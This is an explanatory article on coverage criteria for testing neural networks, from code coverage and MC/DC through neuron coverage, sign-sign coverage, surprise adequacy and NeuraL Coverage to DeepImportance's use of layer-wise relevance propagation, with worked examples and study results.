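# Using interpretability to define test targets inside neural networks

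## How code coverage defines test targets, and why it fails for neural networks

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Programmers use it to find code that no test has run, and it forms part of the safety evidence for software in aircraft and cars. Since 2017, software engineers have tried to develop a similar measure for neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject. It is difficult to decide what to count because a network, unlike a program, doesn't come with a ready list of parts. One line of work therefore takes its list from interpretability research, which studies what the internals of a trained network do.

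A test case pairs an input with a check on the output, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. A coverage criterion is a rule that selects a set of items in the software, called test targets, and defines when an input exercises one. The coverage score is the share of targets that the suite exercises at least once. A suite is adequate by a given criterion if it exercises all the targets, or whatever share the testers agreed on beforehand, so testers can use coverage to decide when to stop. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA, insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing.

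### Coverage criteria for programs

The simplest criterion, statement coverage, makes every executable statement a target. Hayhurst and colleagues show its weakness with two lines of code:

```
if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x
if (z = 2) or (y > 1) then z := z + 1
```

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement here. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still pass.

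Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Adding a second test with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, which skips both assignments, achieves this. Path coverage makes each complete route through the code a target. Two if-statements in a row give four routes, ten give 1,024, and a loop can make the number unlimited, so testers can rarely achieve full path coverage.

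None of this covers the individual conditions within a decision that combines several. The table uses the decision "A or B" as an example, where TF means a test in which A is true and B is false. It shows which tests satisfy each criterion and which incorrect versions of the code would still pass them.

| Criterion | Tests that suffice | Wrong versions that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | A alone |
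| Condition/decision coverage (each condition and the decision take both values) | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both |
| Multiple condition coverage (every combination) | TT, TF, FT, FF | none |

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", going from FF to TF changes only A and flips the result, and going from FF to FT does the same for B. MC/DC is attractive because a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2^n to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, and two of those expressions had 36 conditions or more. With 36 independent inputs, covering every combination would take about 69 billion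 tests, while MC/DC could take as few as 37.

Safety standards require stricter coverage for software whose failure could do more harm. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the aviation standard DO-178B requires statement coverage at software levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and MC/DC only at A, the most critical level. Its successor, DO-178C, still requires decision coverage at A and B, according to Qt, a vendor of testing tools. The automotive standard ISO 26262 grades components from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). Qt says it recommends branch coverage at A and highly recommends it from B upwards. NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100 percent MC/DC for safety-critical software and lists ASIL D as the automotive counterpart.

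In this regime, engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that none of the tests reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. Writing extra tests from the code just to raise the coverage score defeats the purpose, because testers would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct and could never discover a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement.

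### The same function without a branch

A neural network consists of neurons, small computing units arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers x1, x2, …, xk from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant c, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice for this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

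activation = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wk·xk + c), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron's output is called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's outputs come close to the labels. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has more than 60,000 adjustable numbers, and the image classifier VGG-16 has more than 100 million (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*).

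Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, use a program that returns the larger of two numbers to contrast code with networks, and the example repays working through. Here is the ordinary version:

```
if a > b: return a
else:     return b
```

It has two branches and needs two tests, say (5, 3) and (3, 5). The second version has no if-statement:

```
return b + ReLU(a - b)
```

For (5, 3) it computes 3 + 2 = 5, and for (3, 5) it computes 5 + 0 = 5. The two programs agree on every input, but here any single test runs every statement, so a coverage tool reports 100 percent after the first test. Suppose the programmer had forgotten the ReLU and written b + (a - b), which always returns a. The test (5, 3) would pass with full coverage, and the bug would show only when b is larger, as in (3, 5).

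The state of the ReLU now represents the distinction that the if-statement made. The ReLU is on when a is larger and off when b is. The equivalent of branch coverage would require one input with the ReLU on and one with it off.

Counting the branches in ReLU's comparison achieves very little in a real network. All the neurons share one ReLU routine, and almost any input turns some of them on and others off, so a single test would cover both branches.

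### Why control flow does not carry over

Real networks behave like the second program, but on a much larger scale. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes their basic form as a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The underlying code may branch, but mostly on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a truck therefore run largely the same lines and branches. Fuzzers have found many serious bugs in ordinary software by mutating inputs at random and keeping those that reach new code. This method gives little guidance for neural networks, because mutated inputs rarely reach new code.

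The weights determine whether the network labels an image a dog or a truck. With weights from a different training run, the same lines of code would grade X-rays instead. A statement-coverage report would look identical for both networks, and for a network with random weights that had learned nothing. Among machine learning models, this problem is particular to neural networks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 assessment of ISO 26262, finds that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to decision trees, whose learned logic takes the form of branches. For machine learning in general, the paper rates the standard's coverage requirement "not directly applicable" and recommends keeping the requirement's intent while looking for similar metrics.

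The obvious fix is to treat neurons' on/off states as branches. Neuron coverage, the first criterion of this kind, considers each neuron separately, so it misses combinations of states, even though the network's answer depends on them. But there are too many combinations to test them all, since n ReLUs allow up to 2^n on/off patterns, or about 10^30 for 100 neurons.

Many of those patterns can never occur. To write the larger-of-two function purely with ReLUs takes three of them:

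max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns, but ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) cannot both be on, which rules out two. Of the remaining six, two occur only when b is exactly zero. The gap is much wider for 100 first-layer ReLUs with two inputs. Each ReLU is on to one side of a straight line across the input plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 10^30 patterns can occur.

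For an image with thousands of pixels, the geometric limit is far looser, and testers do not know how many patterns are reachable, so they lack the denominator for a coverage score. A solver can check whether some array of pixels produces a given pattern, but it cannot check every pattern, and the array it finds may not resemble anything a camera would record. Unreachable code in a program is usually a defect that should be removed, whereas a network can have unreachable patterns without being defective, and no test can hit those targets.

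Counting every distinct internal state as a target does not work either. Odena and Goodfellow considered treating each new activation vector as new coverage but rejected the idea because nearly every input produces one. Xie and colleagues describe the general problem as how coarse or fine the targets should be. A few inputs can cover all the coarse targets while leaving whole kinds of decision untested, but fine targets require a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger almost the same decision.

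Choosing a better unit to cover would still leave testers without a specification for it. An engineer who finds an untested branch in a braking controller's code can look up the requirement behind it and write a test with a known right answer. Neuron 214 of layer 6 has no such requirement. Gerasimou and colleagues attribute this to training, in which developers supply data but don't specify the mechanism the network should learn from it. A tester can still check the final output against a label. But if a neuron stays inactive throughout a test suite, the tester can't tell from the requirements whether the tests have a gap, the neuron is redundant or the inactivity is a cause for concern.

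Repair also differs between conventional programs and neural networks. When a test fails in a newly covered branch, the programmer knows where to start reading and often finds a line to correct. A network's wrong classification results from thousands or millions of weights acting together. The usual remedy is to add data and retrain, which can change weights throughout the network, so a neuron that was a test target may respond to something else afterward.

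### What a coverage score is worth in ordinary software

Coverage is an imperfect measure of test quality for ordinary programs too. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They scored each suite by mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of the program, each with one small error such as a reversed condition, and the score is the share of faulty copies the suite detects. They then correlated the ranking of suites by coverage with the ranking by errors detected, using a measure that is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

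Across test suites of all sizes, Inozemtseva and Holmes found a mostly moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness at detecting errors. But larger suites cover more code and also detect more errors, so the researchers compared suites with equal numbers of tests, and the correlation fell to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. It held up best for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, where it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 on one of the two measures of effectiveness. Stricter coverage criteria hardly helped, because suites that covered many statements also covered many decisions and conditions. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not serve as a quality target.

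That conclusion is still widely cited, for instance by Sion and April (2026) in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a paper on checking software that AI agents write. Holmes himself co-wrote a serious reply to it, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that developers never pick a fixed number of tests at random, so correlations within such samples are weak evidence about practice. They also point out that when the outcome is only whether a suite detects a fault, even a perfect relationship yields a correlation of at most about 0.8, and of 0.58 if nine suites in ten detect the fault. This objection applies less to the 2014 study, which measured effectiveness as a fraction, than to later work that copied its design. In their own experiment on 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues built suites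 by adding tests one at a time, each only if it raised coverage. These suites detected more faults on average than random suites of the same size.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage is a decent guide to which test to add next, but a much less reliable measure of a finished suite's quality, and a low score is more informative than a high one. Chen and colleagues also propose rating a single target by the probability that a test which hits it will detect a given fault. A branch with a bug in it can rate highly, since entering the branch is often enough to trigger the bug. Whether anything inside a neural network would rate as highly is an open question, and Guo and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

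Xie and colleagues respond that a criterion should follow the network's decision logic, so testers must recover some of that logic before they measure coverage. Researchers who take this approach first use an interpretability method to find which internals are relevant to the network's decisions, or what those internals represent. They then group the results into a list of targets short enough to test. Ideally, the network reaches its answers in much the same way for any two inputs that hit the same target. Finally, they run the test suite and compute a score. The score depends on the interpretation as much as on the tests, so if the interpretation is wrong, the testers will have the wrong targets.

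## Neuron coverage: every neuron as a test target

The first coverage criteria for neural networks made every neuron a test target, without interpreting what it contributed to a decision. Researchers call these structural criteria, and they are the baseline for later proposals. Several groups have checked whether a higher coverage score goes with more failures found or a more robust network, and mostly it does not.

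### The DeepXplore and DeepGauge criteria

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a program that searches for inputs on which neural networks fail. A test exercises a neuron if it raises the neuron's activation above a threshold t, so that

neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) describes how DeepXplore takes an existing image and keeps adjusting it, for instance by changing the lighting, until networks built for the same task give different answers. Disagreement marks the image as a probable failure, so nobody has to label it. However, Sekhon found that when all the networks make the same mistake, the program records their answer as correct.

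A single threshold treats a barely active neuron and a very active one alike. In 2018 Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. Most of them start from the training data, which the tester runs through the network to find the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write the criteria as formulas. In words, they are:

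| Criterion | Test targets | A test exercises a target if |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | each neuron | its activation exceeds t |
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's training range | the activation falls in that section |
| Boundary coverage | two regions per neuron, below and above its training range | the activation falls in that region |
| Strong activation coverage | one region per neuron, above its training range | the activation falls in that region |
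| Top-k coverage | each neuron | it is among the k most active in its layer |

The number of targets can be very large. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) follows earlier work in using 1,000 sections per neuron, which would give a network of 10,000 neurons ten million targets. Some targets are also impossible to reach. If a ReLU neuron was off for even one training input, its training range starts at zero and no test can push its activation lower, so half of its boundary targets can never be covered.

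### Full coverage without a single "yes"

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what these criteria can miss:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), and the answer is "yes" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5

The input (1, 0) turns on h1, and (0, 1) turns on h2, so these two tests give 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. But in both cases the sum is 1 and the answer is "no", so the tests would miss an error in how the network produces a "yes".

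Finer sections do not help. If the training inputs ran from 0 to 1 in each coordinate and each neuron's range is divided into 1,000 sections, the 1,000 tests (0.0005, 0.9995), (0.0015, 0.9985) through (0.9995, 0.0005) exercise every section of both neurons. The coordinates of each test add up to 1, so the network answers "no" every time. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) complete top-1 coverage, since each makes a different neuron the most active. Strong activation coverage needs an activation above 1 from each neuron. The tests (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2) achieve this, but their coordinates add up to 1.2 and the network still answers "no".

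The answer depends on the two activations together, but a test suite can satisfy each of these criteria without ever making both high at once. In a network this small, a tester would notice from the outputs that "yes" never appears. In a deep network, the untested combination may be in a middle layer, where there are no labels to show that it is missing.

### Sign-sign coverage

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, took their cue from MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. In their version a neuron plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. The test targets are pairs of neurons in successive layers. Two tests exercise a pair under sign-sign coverage if

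- the earlier neuron switches between on and off from one test to the other,
- every other neuron in its layer stays as it was, and
- the later neuron switches too.

To apply this to the example, treat the final comparison as a third neuron, d = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5), which is on when the answer is "yes". The input (−1, 1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so d is off. Moving to (1, 1) switches h1 on, leaves h2 on and switches d on, which exercises the pair (h1, d). Moving from (1, −1) to (1, 1) does the same for (h2, d). Three tests achieve full coverage, and no suite can achieve it without a "yes". (The inputs are negative because Sun and colleagues count a neuron whose weighted sum is exactly zero as on.)

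Sign-sign coverage misses some changes in the network's answer. For example, going from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) changes the answer from "no" to "yes" without switching h1 or h2. To cover such cases, Sun and colleagues define three related criteria in which a large enough change of value can replace the switch in the earlier neuron, the later one or both. The three tests above also miss an error despite their perfect score. If the network should output "yes" only when both features are present, its "yes" to (2, −1) is wrong, because x1 alone has pushed the sum past 1.5.

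Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, since a neuron that switches between two tests must be on for one of them. It also takes far more computation. Two successive layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs, and for each pair the tester needs two inputs that differ in the state of just one neuron in the earlier layer. Random inputs seldom meet this condition, so Sun and colleagues constructed the tests. Once they fix which neurons are on, a ReLU network reduces to linear equations, and a standard solver can look for the nearest input that meets the condition.

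On ten small networks that read handwritten digits, this method reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7 to 100 percent. Between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that the criterion helps find faults, but they had set the solver to minimise the change to the input, so the search favoured adversarial examples whichever pair of neurons it was targeting.

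### Surprise adequacy

In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed measuring how far a test input's activations lie from those that the training data produced, rather than which neurons the input activates. They named this distance surprise adequacy. One version estimates how densely the training activations cluster around the new ones, using only training examples of the class that the network predicts. Another compares the distance to the nearest training example of the same class with the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class. To calculate coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into sections, often 1,000, and counts the share that the test suite hits. A high-scoring suite therefore contains inputs that range from familiar to strange. The tester has to judge where to set the upper limit of the range, because an extremely surprising input may be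 irrelevant, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign reader.

### How soon the scores fill up

A coverage score is of little use if almost any test suite reaches the maximum. According to Sekhon, Sun and colleagues showed that 25 random inputs bring neuron coverage close to 100 percent. On LeNet-1, the smallest of the LeNet family, Sekhon reached full coverage with only two inputs found by DeepXplore's search. The search then kept finding many more failures, which is a more serious problem because a tester who stopped at 100 percent would have missed them.

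Coverage does not always saturate, however. In the same paper, ten random inputs exercised an average of only 30.5 percent of neurons across three LeNets. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, through networks from the LeNet family. The images covered all the neurons in LeNet-1 and 90.6 percent of those in LeNet-4.

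The threshold affects the score more than either figure suggests. When Usman and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75 on the same images, LeNet-1's score fell from 100 to 23.8 percent. ResNet-20, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, scored 99.2 percent at a threshold of 0.5 but only 14.0 percent at 0.75. The number of sections has a similar effect, since LeNet-1 scored 95 percent with ten sections per neuron and 60 percent with 1,000. Scores for strong activation coverage are low because ordinary test images rarely push a neuron beyond its training range. LeNet-1 scored just 0.87 percent on the full MNIST test set. A tester can obtain nearly any score from one suite by choosing the criterion and its settings, and has no requirement to check that choice against.

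### Do higher scores go with more failures?

In early experiments, researchers added adversarial inputs to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that the criterion responded to faults. Chen and colleagues (a different team from the Chen, Gopinath and colleagues who replied to Inozemtseva and Holmes) noticed a flaw in this method, since adding the inputs also doubled the size of the test set. They started with 5,000 ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which gave ResNet-20 a k-multisection score of 58.5 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised the score to 63.8 percent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 percent.

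For their main study they therefore held the size constant, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for Java programs. They used nine pairings of a dataset with a network, covering digits, photographs, driving and speech. For each pairing and each attack (an algorithm for producing adversarial inputs), they assembled 500 test sets of the same size, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then checked whether sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs had higher coverage, again using a rank correlation, whose lowest value, −1, means that one order reverses the other.

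The table shows results for the six image classifiers, using test sets of 1,000 images and a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger, more varied photographs.

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Top-k | Strong activation | Surprise (density version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
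| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.71 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The correlation for neuron coverage never reached 0.4, the threshold Chen and colleagues use for a moderate correlation, in any of the 29 combinations of network and attack. The correlation for K-multisection coverage reached 0.4 once and was significantly negative 13 times. Strong activation coverage did best among the structural criteria, with correlations of at least 0.4 in five combinations.

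Chen and colleagues tried sign-sign coverage only on a small scale because it takes so long to compute. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs. All the simpler criteria did better on the same network and attack, even though sign-sign coverage has the strongest claim to follow cause and effect inside the network. One network and one attack are too few to be conclusive, but the result is compatible with what Sun and colleagues reported, because they used the criterion to construct tests, whereas Chen and colleagues used it to grade finished test sets. In ordinary software, too, coverage is more useful for choosing the next test than for measuring the whole suite.

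Surprise did better than any structural criterion, with moderate to very strong correlations for five of the nine pairings. But these successes were mostly on simple data, and they depended on the upper limit of the range, which testers have no rule for setting. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20.

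*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for the poor performance of structural criteria. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that adversarial inputs are spread widely through the same regions as ordinary ones. If both kinds of input land in the same sections and activate the same neurons, counting sections and neurons cannot tell them apart. Li and colleagues used only two datasets. They also suggested that earlier successes in finding errors may have come more from searching for adversarial inputs than from raising coverage.

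The share of adversarial inputs is a debatable measure of a test suite, because those inputs are made to fool the network and a suite consisting entirely of them would be a poor test of how it handles ordinary photographs. When Chen and colleagues used only ordinary inputs and counted the ones the network got wrong, no criterion, including surprise, correlated even moderately with that count. They attributed this partly to the networks making so few errors that the test sets barely differed. The objection that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues raised about Java test suites also applies here, because developers don't build suites by mixing inputs in random proportions.

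### Does testing for coverage make a network better?

Other researchers studied what happens when developers act on coverage, rather than grading random test sets. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. They added a term that rewarded the attack for activating more neurons. Yang and colleagues report that this made PGD worse at producing adversarial examples, which suggests that pursuing neuron coverage interferes with finding failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues also drew attention to whether the altered images still look natural. A coverage score does not measure this, so an unnatural image that activates a new neuron raises the score as much as a natural one would.

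Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its inputs. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on the resulting adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks. Their main measure of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's answer.

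Neuron coverage correlated with the CLEVER score at between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. (The scale is again −1 to 1, but the calculation differs from that of Chen and colleagues.) The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10. This part of the study used the same test images for all networks on a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the tests. The results are therefore evidence against using coverage to choose between networks, which Usman and colleagues nevertheless recommend, but weaker evidence on whether coverage can rank test suites.

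Dong and colleagues also retrained the network on the adversarial examples and compared its gain in robustness with how much those examples had raised each coverage score. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and the correlation was negative for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues replicated and extended a study by Yan and colleagues, who had doubted that retraining on tests with higher coverage improves a network. They used DeepHunter, a program that alters images at random, for instance by rotating or blurring them, and keeps those that raise coverage. They then compared retraining on two groups of altered images. The network had misclassified every image in both groups, but only those in the first group had raised its coverage. If coverage identifies valuable tests, retraining on the first group should produce the better network. Yang and colleagues found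 no significant difference on any of 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference, but in this experiment, using coverage to choose which failures to retrain on had no measurable benefit.

Attacks that follow the gradient, such as PGD, also caused more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. But training a network to withstand gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and it lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. This held even when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels, which resemble the changes a gradient attack makes. Coverage-guided testing can therefore find failures that training against gradient attacks does not fix. It is less clear whether the coverage score helped find them, since DeepHunter's random alterations might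 have found the same failures without it.

### Scoring a whole layer

The best-developed reply that still avoids interpretation is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They agree that the older criteria fail, but argue that the problem is measuring neurons individually. Neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one at a time discards the pattern that carries the information, and dividing each neuron's activation range into sections discards more. NLC instead measures how widely a whole layer's activations spread over the test suite.

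The calculation uses the covariance of two neurons, which is positive if their activations tend to rise together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and zero if neither tendency prevails. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how much its activation varies from test to test. For a layer of m neurons,

layer score = (1/m²) × the sum of |covariance of neuron i and neuron j| over all i and j

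NLC is the sum of these scores over all layers. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of sections, so it avoids the arbitrariness seen in Usman and colleagues' figures. A new test can lower a variance, so Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it would rise.

They tested whether NLC's score reflects the variety of a test suite, which the correlation studies had not examined. They compared the 10,000 real test images of CIFAR-10 with two sets made by repeatedly adding random noise to only 100 of those images. A score that reflects variety should rank the real images first. The figures below are for ResNet-50 and show how much each set added to the score already reached with the training data.

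| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| k-multisection (k = 100) | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

K-multisection coverage was three times as high for noisy copies of 100 photographs as for 10,000 different photographs. NLC ranked the sets correctly for this network and for the others in the comparison.

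NLC also rose for adversarial examples, but so did boundary coverage, and Yuan and colleagues ran a control to find out why. They altered 1,000 test images in the same ways, but too weakly to change the network's answers. With one of the two attacks, these harmless images still gave ResNet-50 a boundary coverage of 3.33 percent, against zero for the full test set of 10,000. Boundary coverage had been responding to the alteration, not the failure. NLC was 0.13 for the harmless images, well below the 1.03 for the full test set. This is good evidence that harmless alterations are less likely to inflate NLC, although the harmless set was also ten times smaller. When Yuan and colleagues used the criteria to guide a search for failures, NLC led to a higher error rate than the older criteria or random alteration did.

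The two-neuron network shows that a test can make a suite more thorough without increasing its measured spread. With the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1), each hidden neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the layer score is (4 × 0.25)/4 = 0.25. Adding (1, 1), the only test that produces a "yes", reduces both variances to 2/9 and changes the covariance to −1/9. The layer score would fall to about 0.17, so the updating rule keeps it at 0.25, and the most important test in the suite adds nothing to that layer's score. The test does raise the output's score, if the tester measures that too, because the sum h1 + h2 takes a new value there. In a deep network, a new combination in a middle layer may have no such visible effect on later layers.

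NLC did not end the dispute, which the 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still lists as open. NLC scores have no upper limit, so a score is not a fraction of a total. The same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images score 1.03 on ResNet-50 and 404 on VGG-16. NLC also has no test targets, so a tester can't tell from a low score which behaviour to test next. Neuron coverage at least identifies the neurons that no test has activated, though the tester may not know what they do.

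## DeepImportance: testing the neurons that contribute most to a decision

DeepImportance is a method for testing the neurons that contribute most to a network's decisions. Gerasimou and colleagues published it in 2020, when most coverage criteria still treated all neurons alike. It uses an interpretability method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to select a handful of neurons in one layer, then measures how many combinations of their activation levels a test suite has exercised. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer.

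### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. LRP takes one class's score and divides it among the neurons in the last layer before the scores. It then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons in the previous layer, and so on back to the pixels. The portion a neuron receives is its relevance.

Suppose that two neurons feed into a score. Neuron A has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.1, and neuron B has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2:

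score = 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4

B supplies 83 percent of the score, although A is four times as active. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 2 would count A as covered but not B.

One layer further down, the score is no longer a simple sum, so LRP needs a rule for dividing it. Bach and colleagues set two conditions. A neuron's relevance must equal the total it receives from the layer above, and it must hand on that same total to the layer below. Their basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's activation. In the version that Gerasimou and colleagues use, the relevance R(j) of neuron j is

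R(j) = sum over k of [ a(j)·w(j,k) / (sum over i of a(i)·w(i,k) + ε) ] × R(k)

Here a(j) is the activation of neuron j, w(j,k) is its weight into neuron k of the next layer, and i runs over all the neurons in j's layer. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

To continue the example, let the inputs be two pixels, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with A = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2) = 4 and B = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1. Ignoring ε, the rule gives:

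| Pixel | From A (relevance 0.4) | From B (relevance 2.0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2 | 2.0 × 2/1 = 4.0 | 4.2 |
| x2 | 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2 | 2.0 × (−1)/1 = −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The negative relevance of x2 means that this pixel lowered the score. Setting it to zero would indeed raise the score, to 4.2.

The relevances add up to 2.4 in every layer, which is called the conservation property. This follows from the formula because the fractions for all the neurons below a given neuron k add up to 1, so together they receive exactly R(k). In practice the property holds only approximately, because Bach and colleagues show that ε and the constant each neuron adds to its sum both absorb some relevance. Gerasimou and colleagues spread the constant's share over the layer's inputs.

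More than one way of dividing a score satisfies conservation. Bach and colleagues point out that one could also divide it in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. In the example, x1 would then receive 1.68 and x2 0.72. These still add up to 2.4, but x2 now appears to support a score that it lowered. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy. One popular rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) say that no single rule works equally well for all models. A list of "most relevant" neurons may therefore change with the rule.

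Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, measures how much the score would change if an activation changed slightly. For a simple weighted sum, it returns the weight, or its square, regardless of the activation. A would get 0.01 and B would get 4. If B were inactive for another image, its relevance would be zero because it would contribute nothing to the score, but its sensitivity would still be 4. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, because a motorbike-like shape there would raise the score, while LRP highlights the scooter. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as the difference between asking what makes an image more or less a car and asking what makes it a car.

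Gerasimou and colleagues chose relevance because they wanted to find the neurons that account for the decision. But a tester looking for failures might reasonably prefer sensitivity, which identifies the neurons through which a small change could most easily alter the answer.

### From relevance to a coverage score

DeepImportance turns relevance into test targets in five steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and add up each neuron's relevance over all the inputs.
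2. Keep the m neurons with the highest totals in one layer.
3. Divide each of these neurons' training activations into clusters.
4. Make every combination of clusters, one from each neuron, a test target.
5. Run the test suite and calculate the share of combinations it exercises.

Gerasimou and colleagues normally use the penultimate layer and set m to 6, 8, 10 or 12. LRP reaches that layer in one step from the output, so a neuron's relevance is essentially its activation times its weight, as for A and B above. LRP propagates relevance through more than one layer only if the tester picks an earlier layer.

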